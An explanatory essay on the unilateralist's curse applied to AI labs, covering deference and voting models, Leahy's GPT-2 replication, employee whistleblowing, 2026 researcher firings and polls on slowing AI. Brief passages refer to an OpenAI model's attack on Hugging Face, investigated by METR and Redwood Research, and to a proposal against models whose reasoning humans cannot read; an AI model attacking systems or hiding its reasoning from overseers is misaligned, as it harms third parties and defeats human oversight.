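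Deferring to the group's judgment works only as well as the actor knows what the others think. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common, and an actor whose own estimate is +0.5 knows nothing about the others' views. On average, half of its estimate is error, so it should expect the step to be worth +0.25. It should therefore think each of the others is more likely than not to approve. It predicts a majority in favour and goes ahead, as a naive actor would.

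So an actor imagining the vote needs some outside information, such as that the others have considered the step and declined to take it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how many others share their views. They still expect the rule to help somewhat, provided the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

The actors could also let one member decide for all. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as an example, a rule that the tallest person able to take the step follows their own judgment and everyone else holds back. In the basic example, this cuts the risk of taking a bad step from 57.8% to 15.9%, because only one estimate counts. Under the same rule, the group also misses a good step 15.9% of the time.

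A group can choose who decides by height without any discussion, as long as everyone can tell who that person is. This rule removes the group's bias completely, even though height has nothing to do with good judgment. But it ignores everyone else's evidence and offers no protection if the person who decides is careless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues think people are very unlikely to accept it.

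### A student's copy of GPT-2

In 2019 an undergraduate faced a small version of the decision labs now face about whether to publish weights. That February, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation, so it published smaller versions first and held back the largest.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours training his own copy of GPT-2, using free computing power from Google. In June he announced, in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, that he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He invited others to share their evidence but kept the decision for himself.

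OpenAI staff told Leahy what misuse they feared, but he still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that although GPT-2 itself probably posed little danger, the AI field was only beginning to accept that a lab might take its time over a release. The researcher thought this custom could matter a great deal once models became dangerous. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private.

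He had also overestimated his model. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he reports that OpenAI helped him establish that it was much weaker than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where a lower score is better, his model scored 43.8 and OpenAI's scored 18.7. He doubted his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, and admitted he had acted rashly by announcing it before testing it properly. He still did not release it, partly because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model and partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

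Talking to others therefore corrected his estimate, but he changed his decision because of an argument that gave him reason to defer even if he was right that GPT-2 was harmless. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, fit the slogan about complying in action even better. It trained a similar model and thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated, but still followed OpenAI's release schedule.

That August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained, at Brown University, their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, and they published its weights. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. OpenAI released the original in November, as the last stage of its planned release, and noted that others had released larger models since August. Leahy's restraint had kept a large copy of GPT-2 off the internet for about seven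 weeks at most, and it may have made no practical difference because his copy was so weak.

### When only some actors defer

One actor's restraint lowers the risk only a little if the other four stay naive. The table shows what happens in the basic example as more actors agree to be bound by a majority vote of all five. Those who don't agree still vote, but act on their own estimates whatever the result.

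| Actors who abide by the vote | Harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% |
| 1 | 49.9% |
| 2 | 40.4% |
| 3 | 29.5% |
| 4 | 17.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% |

Each new participant reduces the risk by more than the one before, from 8 percentage points for the first to 14 for the last. With four participants, almost all the remaining risk comes from the holdout, which, judging alone, wrongly approves the step 15.9% of the time.

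The holdout is also unlikely to be typical of the group, because actors who expect to lose the vote, or who stand to profit from the step, have the most reason to stay out. If the holdout overestimates the value of the step by an extra 1, perhaps because it wants the revenue, the risk with four participants is 50.7%, about the same as when only one typical actor takes part.

An agreement to defer that the actors make early, and that someone can enforce later, is much more useful than a last-minute appeal. Before a particular proposal comes up, no actor knows whether it will be the optimist whom the others outvote, so each can see the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. Once the actors have made their estimates, the optimist believes that the rule is about to prevent something good.

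### Binding a lab that disagrees

Several kinds of body could collect the AI labs' evidence or count their votes, but few could make a lab obey a decision it thought was wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. Such an association is a natural place to share evidence, and it could hold a vote. But companies join by choice, so a member that lost the vote could leave and release its model. The association would also have no power over developers that never joined.

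Outside evaluators embedded in a lab could learn things its rivals can't, especially about how the lab uses its models internally. They would help most with the first remedy, sharing evidence, if the lab let them report their findings to those rivals. The lab's executives could still hear their objections and go ahead, unless a contract or a law let the evaluators block a decision.

A voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House could commit all signatories to the same checks. A company that broke it would damage its reputation but not break the law. Such promises are stronger when the government can apply pressure in other ways, as it could when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon after imposing export controls on Anthropic.

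Those controls took the choice away from Anthropic, even though it disagreed. But one government imposed them without asking the other labs or countries for their judgment, so it was still not a group decision.

A dialogue between the United States and China would address the competition between them that national laws leave unresolved. Talks let the two governments exchange evidence, but neither government can outvote the other, and both are free to leave. Binding them would require an agreement with a way to check compliance, like the verified ban that Kokotajlo's team imagines in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

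Suppose they agreed that neither country would allow a certain kind of system unless both approved it. If their errors were independent, the chance of taking a harmful step worth −1 would be 2.5%, compared with 29.2% if either could go ahead alone. But they would have a 29.2% chance of missing a good step worth +1, because either could veto it.

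## Objections to deference and the replies

A group that defers to its majority gives up some good steps to avoid harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not clear that the world would have been better off if everyone in history had followed their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with people who defied their contemporaries.

### Galileo and Ellsberg

The 2013 version of the paper includes an example, dropped from the 2016 article, that Bostrom and colleagues call embarrassing for their argument. The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a note, they add that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

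Galileo also published observations and arguments that other people could check. Sharing evidence is one way to comply with the principle, so silencing him would have prevented a form of compliance.

Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Other people with clearance to read the documents could also have leaked them, but most presumably thought that this would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret.

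One of several replies from Bostrom and colleagues is that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the rest, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This could explain why the record looks so favourable, but it doesn't show that acting alone did harm overall. If nine lone acts out of ten each did 1 unit of harm and the tenth did 20 units of good, the average act would still be worth +1.1. With AI, the extreme outcomes could be the bad ones. If the harms and benefits in this example were swapped, the average AI release would be worth −1.1, even though nine out of ten went well.

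Another reply, which appears only in the 2013 paper, is that people who defied authority to pursue new knowledge may have been lucky, just as a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. Luck seems a weak explanation for centuries of success, because a bad betting strategy should lose in the long run. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the bets were correlated. Everyone was in effect making the same bet, that science and innovation would turn out to be beneficial, and a single bet can easily pay off.

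They also suggest that if past scholars deferred too much to authority for other reasons, the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them back towards the right amount of independence.

If people were merely lucky in the past, they should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if the curse was correcting for too much deference, adopting the principle would make things worse unless that deference has since faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, where prizes now go to people who are original and first.

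### When people already hold back

Some critics think the pressure to conform is still far too strong. They point to people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who introduced handwashing at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847 and saw deaths fall sharply, but many other doctors rejected his conclusions. People who disagree with a group still risk losing friends, funding and promotions, and finding a better way to do things is already hard. On this view, a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress, and anyone worried about a particular step should argue about its specific harms.

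People may already be correcting for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes this point about careful reasoners, and zachfreitasgroff suggests in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that instinct could have the same effect. If people naturally conform more than they should when deciding alone, they may conform by about the right amount in a unilateralist situation. Following the principle as well would then make them too cautious.

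The earlier model of five careful actors, whose best threshold for acting is 1.13, shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone already uses this threshold by instinct, then learns about the curse and adds another 1.13. The last column assumes that steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

| Threshold | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step missed | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
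| 0 (naive actors) | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| 1.13 (best) | 8.0% | 5% | 0.43 |
| 2.26 (corrected twice) | 0.3% | 57.8% | 0.21 |

Correcting for the unilateralist's curse twice loses as much as not correcting at all, though the loss comes from missed benefits instead of harm. Actors therefore need to know how cautious they already are before they can tell whether deference would help.

In AI, the objection is much stronger for employees who speak out than for labs that release models. An employee who publicly contradicts a lab may lose their job. A lab has little reason to be too hesitant, because releasing a model first can bring it revenue and influence.

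The advice to argue about specific harms is partly right, because the number of people who could take a step is not evidence that the step is bad. But a lab's assessment of those harms may contain the mistake the principle is meant to correct.

A common reply to the historical examples is that modern technology can do irreversible harm to the whole world. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would probably have invented it a little later, whereas a new technology that is dangerous enough might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Critics answer that people in every age could have said their own inventions were different.

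People can judge a particular step by how far its harm could spread and whether anyone could undo it, without settling whether this age is special. Past successes are a reasonable guide to releasing a new chatbot feature that the company can withdraw the next day, but a poor guide to publishing the weights of a model that could help attackers everywhere.

### Whether institutions already solve the problem

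Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often keep the damage small. He writes that most cities could afford to release sulfate aerosols, but that it seems very unlikely one would start a global project while the rest of the world objected. Countries usually handle such matters through long, tedious negotiations in which they share information and compare estimates.

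Armstrong's best example is drug development. A researcher searching for new drugs by computer finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but the program also warns of possible side effects. Many other researchers are running similar searches. The theory of the curse seems to imply that the researcher should be wary of being the one who goes ahead. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of testing exist to find such dangers.

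In the basic model, the chance that at least one of five researchers wrongly advances a harmful molecule is 57.8%. If the molecule must then pass three independent tests that each catch 80% of harmful drugs, the overall chance that it reaches patients falls to about 0.5%. An early mistake wastes some time and money, while excessive caution could lose a useful drug.

Markets work similarly. Most new businesses fail, so an entrepreneur whose idea everyone else has rejected should probably expect to fail too. But society may still benefit when many people try, since a failed business usually does limited harm to others and a successful one can help many people.

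Armstrong lists three kinds of situation in which institutions offer less protection:

- **Tail risks** are small chances of extreme harm. Armstrong gives the example of experiments that alter flu viruses, which could escape from a laboratory. Ordinary safety reviews were not designed for such dangers. With little data, people also have to rely on theoretical models, so their estimates differ more and the curse gets worse.
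- **Under-regulated areas** include leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to detect and control pollution. The designers should have been more careful because nobody else was likely to catch their mistakes.
- **New technologies** often arrive before any rules do. A large company can give a product to so many people at once that it becomes too popular to regulate, even if it harms a large group.

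He names future AI as an example of all three at once, and explicitly excludes the AI of 2016.

A decade later, American law still leaves much to the labs. As of September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews, but it was still waiting for a hearing. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and on 1 December it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

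Armstrong's objection therefore works for AI products whose faults somebody can find and fix after launch. It fails for published weights, because no later test can stop a harmful model from spreading. It is also weak for AI research inside a lab, because few outsiders can inspect that research.

His conclusion that smaller companies have less need to worry about the curse also needs a qualification. He reasons that governments can more easily regulate smaller companies' products afterwards, but a small developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them any more than a large one can.

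### One opinion counted many times

Deferring to a majority makes sense if the majority knows more than any one member. That may not be true if most members got their opinion from the same source.

Suppose fifteen people vote on a step that is equally likely to be good or bad. Nine of them follow the same adviser, who is right 75% of the time. The other six study the question independently, and each is also right 75% of the time. The nine can always outvote the six, so the majority is right only 75% of the time, compared with 98.3% for fifteen independent voters.

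If the adviser favours the step and all six others oppose it, the odds are 243 to 1 that the step is bad. The step still passes by nine votes to six, and anyone who tried to stop it would look like the unilateralist.

Pressure to agree can also corrupt initially independent opinions. In the first numerical example, four of the five actors correctly judged a step worth −1 to be harmful, while the fifth valued it at +0.2. A secret vote would reject the step by four to one. If the actors instead discussed it in rounds, the four sceptics might replace their estimates with the group's average in each round while the optimist refused to move.

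After one round, the sceptics' estimates are all −1, which is correct. But they keep compromising, and by the tenth round their estimates have risen just above zero. All five now favour the harmful step, although nobody has presented new evidence, because the sceptics have counted the optimist's opinion again in every round.

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models a related problem, in which scientists learn from each other but also like to conform. On the whole, conformity makes the community less successful. In some networks, the scientists also split into lasting camps with different beliefs and actions. The size of the effect depends on how strongly they want to conform and who is connected to whom.

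A group can't easily revive independent judgment when it needs it. As *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) points out, unfamiliar situations are rare and unpredictable, but people have to constantly maintain the ability to deal with them. If a group approves mainly of those who conform, that ability can disappear without anyone wanting to suppress it. A lab that discourages dissent over routine releases may therefore have nobody ready to challenge a much more dangerous one.

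The best answer to the objection that deference suppresses independent judgment is that members can defer in their actions and still think for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues already allow for this in their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Members can write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, vote in secret and keep arguing after they lose. The group then benefits from their independent views, and its decision still binds them all.

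Separating belief from action has a drawback, because some evidence comes only from acting. If Semmelweis had privately believed in handwashing but followed the usual practice, he would have had no fall in deaths to report. A group can reduce this problem by letting dissenters run small trials that are easy to stop. A lab could give a few outside testers access to a model, for example, but it can't test publishing the weights this way because it can't take them back.

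### When the disagreement is about values

The mathematical model of the curse assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity, but people who want different things may disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

Suppose two labs agree that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and will otherwise bring 1 unit of benefit. One lab counts the disaster as a loss of 50 units, so it values the release at +0.49. The other counts it as a loss of 200, so it values the release at −1.01. More test results would not resolve this disagreement, because the labs already agree on the facts.

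As in Abatayo and colleagues' cooling experiment, the more eager side can still decide for both, and the other side's refusal does not show that the eager side has made an error. If the more eager lab should hold back, it has to be for another reason, such as fairness to the people who would bear the risk.

Galileo's dispute with the Church may have been partly of this kind, since the two sides disagreed about how much weight to give religious authority and free enquiry as well as about astronomy. Ellsberg and the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret may likewise have disagreed about what the government owed the public.

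People usually disagree about both facts and values, and it can be hard to tell which matters more. This makes other people's refusals weaker evidence, but still evidence. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and an actor has favourable evidence that is right 75% of the time. Four others with equally reliable evidence all decline.

If the four decided purely on their evidence, the chance that the step is good would be only 3.6%. If each instead had a 50% chance of declining because of its values, whatever its evidence showed, the chance would be 44%. The refusals would then be much weaker evidence, but they would still make the step look slightly more likely to be bad than good.

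A disagreement about values may involve a mistake. If some moral views are better than others, an actor who finds that most thoughtful people reject its view has some reason to reconsider. But many philosophers are suspicious of deferring to others on moral questions, and someone who thinks morality has no right answers will see no error to correct.

This objection limits what the theory of the curse can justify. The theory supports the claim that a lab should learn from its rivals' caution if it wrongly believes its safeguards work. But when a lab knowingly accepts a risk that others find intolerable, protecting them requires a rule rather than better statistics.

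### Deferring to a group that should be opposed

Better coordination within a group can harm outsiders. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving. The cartel will probably collapse if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best, but it may survive if each defers to the others, and society will then be worse off.

The principle of conformity applies only to people who are acting for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note that even gangster bosses might sincerely believe that they serve the common good, and would then think that the principle applied to them.

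AI companies could face a less extreme version. Suppose five labs agreed to keep safety accidents secret because publicity might frighten customers. Any one of them could break the agreement by publishing a report. If the most worried lab deferred to the other four, the secrecy would continue and the public wouldn't get information it needed.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant group need not be limited to those who can act. For example, many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg to release the documents. This avoids the unwelcome conclusion, but the principle then gives no clear answer until somebody has chosen the group.

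The cartel example is therefore a strong objection to deferring automatically to one's peers, but a much weaker objection to agreements that protect outsiders. When labs agree to delay a dangerous release, the public may gain, although the labs could also use such an agreement to protect their profits.

### Employees who disclose risks

AI lab employees are often in a position like Ellsberg's. Many may know about a risk, and any one could reveal it. If 1,000 employees each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly disclosing something harmful, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. A lab therefore has legitimate reasons to guard some of its secrets, particularly those that would help someone build or steal a dangerous model.

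But colleagues' silence may be weak evidence that they think a disclosure would do harm. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would develop AI responsibly. He put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees who faced the same choice and stayed silent may have agreed with him but been unwilling to risk the money.

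In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter about this problem. According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, they asked companies to allow open criticism, stop retaliating against people who raise safety concerns and support an anonymous way to report risks.

Counting the people who speak out can also be misleading. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 signatories of the 2026 letter on pacing AI development made up about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If not signing had counted as a vote against the letter, it would have lost by about ten to one. But some non-signers may never have considered the letter, and others may have agreed with it but feared the consequences of signing.

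Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company said an internal investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext.

The dispute was partly about contact with outside safety researchers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who denies passing any confidential information to reporters. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot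 read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss this proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first.

If the researchers' account is right, they were trying to persuade colleagues, work with outside investigators and get several companies to accept a common rule, so they were not acting as unilateralists. If OpenAI's account is right, they broke rules that protect information whose release nobody could undo. Outsiders cannot decide between the two because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

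The effect on other employees depends only partly on which account is true. Korbak told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. OpenAI replied that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. But if employees believe speaking up is dangerous, the lab will lose some of the independent judgment that makes its decisions more accurate.

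Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risk of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has a clear position in this debate, but the conflict of interest that worries him is real because a company that decides which disclosures are legitimate is judging criticism of itself.

### Where a warning goes

The danger of a mistaken disclosure depends heavily on who receives it. Nobody can take back a model's design once an employee publishes it, but a regulator or auditor who receives a concern in confidence can investigate before anything becomes public. A false alarm then wastes some time, as a poor molecule does in Armstrong's example, while a correct warning could prevent a serious accident.

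A good reporting system would therefore let one person start an investigation but have several people decide what to do about the evidence. The most worried employee would determine only whether somebody looked at it. This keeps most of the benefit of whistleblowing without giving every employee the power to publish dangerous information.

American law provides only part of such a system. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. California's AI safety law includes whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

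A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

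## Whose judgment would count

A lab that wants to follow the group's majority must first know who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among everyone able to take the step, partly because these actors are often easy to identify. They also describe three cases in which this electorate looks wrong, but resolve none of them.

### Three capable actors and millions of others

Suppose three actors could take a step that would affect millions of other people. Two of the three think it would be best to go ahead, but almost all of the other people think it would do more harm than good. A vote among the three would approve the step, while a vote that included everyone would reject it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the wider vote might be morally preferable.

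AI comes close to this case. If three or four companies could sell access to a frontier model, two or three chief executives would make a majority. A vote among them would stop the most optimistic one from deciding alone, but the result would still affect everyone else, who had no vote.

### Labs that chose not to build

An actor may be unable to take a step only because it once judged the step too dangerous and stopped developing the ability. A vote limited to actors that can take the step would exclude that actor while including those that favored the step from the start.

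In the basic model, suppose a system's true value is −1 and each organisation builds it only if its own estimate is positive. The builders estimate the value again before release, but they still hold many of the same beliefs, so the correlation between an organisation's first and second errors is 0.5. An organisation picked at random would wrongly favour release 15.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for one that chose to build the system. A majority of five organisations picked at random would wrongly approve release 3.1% of the time, compared with 30.7% for a majority of five builders.

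AI labs could face this problem if some of them accepted Mikita Balesni's proposal not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. A lab that accepted it would have no such model to release, and so would have no say in whether other labs released theirs, even if it had studied the danger carefully.

Giving a vote to every organisation without a frontier model would not solve the problem. Most of them lack the money, chips or staff to build one, so their lack of a model is no evidence of danger. A lab that abandons a line of research could instead record its reasons and present them if it later asked for a vote.

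### A lab that would ignore the result

In the third case, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think including the fifth nation may be unfair, because the others give up some of their freedom to decide and the fifth gives up none. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept the results of such votes.

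Excluding an actor like this may leave the group no worse off. Suppose five labs are considering a release, and the first release does all the harm. If the fifth lab favours release, it will release whatever the others decide. If it doesn't, release needs the approval of three of the other four, whether or not the fifth has a vote. In the basic model, the probability that a release worth −1 happens is therefore 17.0% either way.

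If every further release adds harm, counting the fifth lab's vote makes things worse. When the other four are split two against two, its vote creates a majority for release and leads all of them to release. The four can avoid this by considering its evidence without counting its vote.

It may be hard to tell in advance which lab will ignore the result of a vote. A company can sincerely promise to abide by the result and later change its policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Labs could make such promises more credible by agreeing to pay a large penalty for breaking them.

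### Accuracy as a reason to include more people

Bostrom and colleagues give epistemic and moral reasons for a wider vote. The epistemic reason is that including more people might make the decision more accurate. On this view, the group might include everyone whose ability to judge the step passes some threshold.

Voters make a group's decision more accurate if they have relevant evidence and their errors are independent, but the people with the most evidence may also share the most errors. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive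 growth in AI than the researchers at frontier labs. The lab researchers may know something the academics don't, or they may share an assumption that the academics are right to doubt.

Outsiders who know less than the labs can still improve a vote if they judge independently. Suppose five labs all rely on the same test, so their majority is right only as often as the test is, 75% of the time. If twenty outsiders join them, each independently right 60% of the time, the majority of all 25 is right 83.8% of the time. But if all twenty outsiders rely on one news story that has a 60% chance of being right, they always outvote the labs, and accuracy falls to 60%.

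### The claim of those affected

The moral reason for a wider vote does not depend on accuracy. A patient has a say in whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows more about it. Political theorists apply a similar idea to collective decisions. Their all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

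In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle's main difficulty, that who is affected depends on what the group decides. Suppose a lab is choosing between keeping a model for internal use and selling it to a few American companies. People in Kenya might seem to have little at stake, but they might have a great deal if the lab could also publish the weights. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore helps determine who can vote. The group could vote on the list first, but it would then need to know who could vote on it.

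Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Taken literally, this gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Critics reply that the principle then can't define separate groups of voters, which was its original purpose.

A worldwide electorate makes more sense for a step that could cause a global catastrophe than for a new chatbot feature. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the underlying intuition as wanting a say in decisions that *significantly* affect one's life. Requiring significant effects would rule out trivial cases, but somebody would still have to decide which effects were significant. Warren also notes that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of who should be included in political decisions. States usually give votes to their own citizens, even when a decision affects people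 elsewhere. When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5, users in other countries lost access too, but they had no vote in American elections.

### How lab leaders and employees might vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who cannot hold a vote should imagine one. Public statements and surveys give some idea of how different groups would vote on the general question of whether to slow AI development.

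The heads of several labs publicly favour slowing down together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. But the same article describes a consensus that no lab can realistically slow down alone. The leaders might therefore vote for a joint slowdown and against one that bound only their own company.

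The US Treasury rejected a national pause for a similar reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's argument that the United States can't pause because China won't. This is an objection to pausing unilaterally, and it would no longer hold if China agreed to a verified joint pause.

The views of lab employees are harder to determine, because the main evidence is a petition. A copy of the signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), lists 1,134 people, 267 of whom signed anonymously. Even the later total of 1,386 may have been only about a tenth of frontier lab staff.

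The letter also did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the passage quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, the signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time". People who wanted to slow down at once and people who hoped never to use the option could both sign this, so the letter cannot show how employees would vote.

### How AI researchers might vote

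AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group invited people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

When asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the researchers chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The 2023 results were similar, but since then the share who wanted a *much* slower pace has risen from 5% to 9%, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power from 5% to 10%.

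None of the three options has a majority in these answers, and the current pace is the least popular first choice. In a vote against slowing down, the current pace would still probably win by about 63% to 34%, because people who want to go faster should prefer it to slowing down. It would beat a faster pace by the same margin, because people who want to slow down should prefer it to speeding up.

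*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 round answered the question on the instructed assumption that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the worry about falling behind a rival, so the answers are weak evidence of support for one project slowing down alone. AI Impacts also thinks its latest sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier labs, which now publish less.

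Newer surveys are smaller or less detailed. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two articles may describe the same survey. If so, there is a majority only when those who would stop development are counted with those who would only slow it.

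The result also depends on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals. Safety researchers mostly wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry had more varied views. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, so their caution would count for little in a majority vote.

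### How the public might vote

The public is more in favour of slowing down. In September 2026 Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and its development should pause. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to continue because more powerful models could bring great benefits. More people favoured pausing than continuing in every country, but often not a majority.

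These six countries do not represent the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A worldwide vote might therefore show less support for a pause.

Pollsters have put the question to Americans in many ways. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked only about speed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) cover polls that stated the purpose of a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that mentioned competition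 with China.

| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute | Adults, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until there is proof that it is safe | 64% for |
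| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, February 2026 | The current speed of AI progress | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% unsure |
| Just Capital | 1,000 adults, August 2026 | Pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation of each model | 72% for |

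All five polls found that a majority favored caution, but they do not measure support for the same policy. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may want better regulation without a pause. Just Capital's 72% combines people who would pause with people who would only slow down. When Public First offered the benefits of more powerful models as the alternative, support for a pause among Americans was at most 50.8%.

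Two polls from September 2026 also seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal to pause development until safeguards were in place and to ban superintelligence completely. Both results can be right if people would accept a temporary pause and a ban on one kind of system, but not an end to all AI development.

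The gap between researchers and the public may partly reflect timing. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, well before the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, while Public First surveyed the public two months after it. A lab also cannot use polls about the general pace of AI to determine how people would vote on a particular model.

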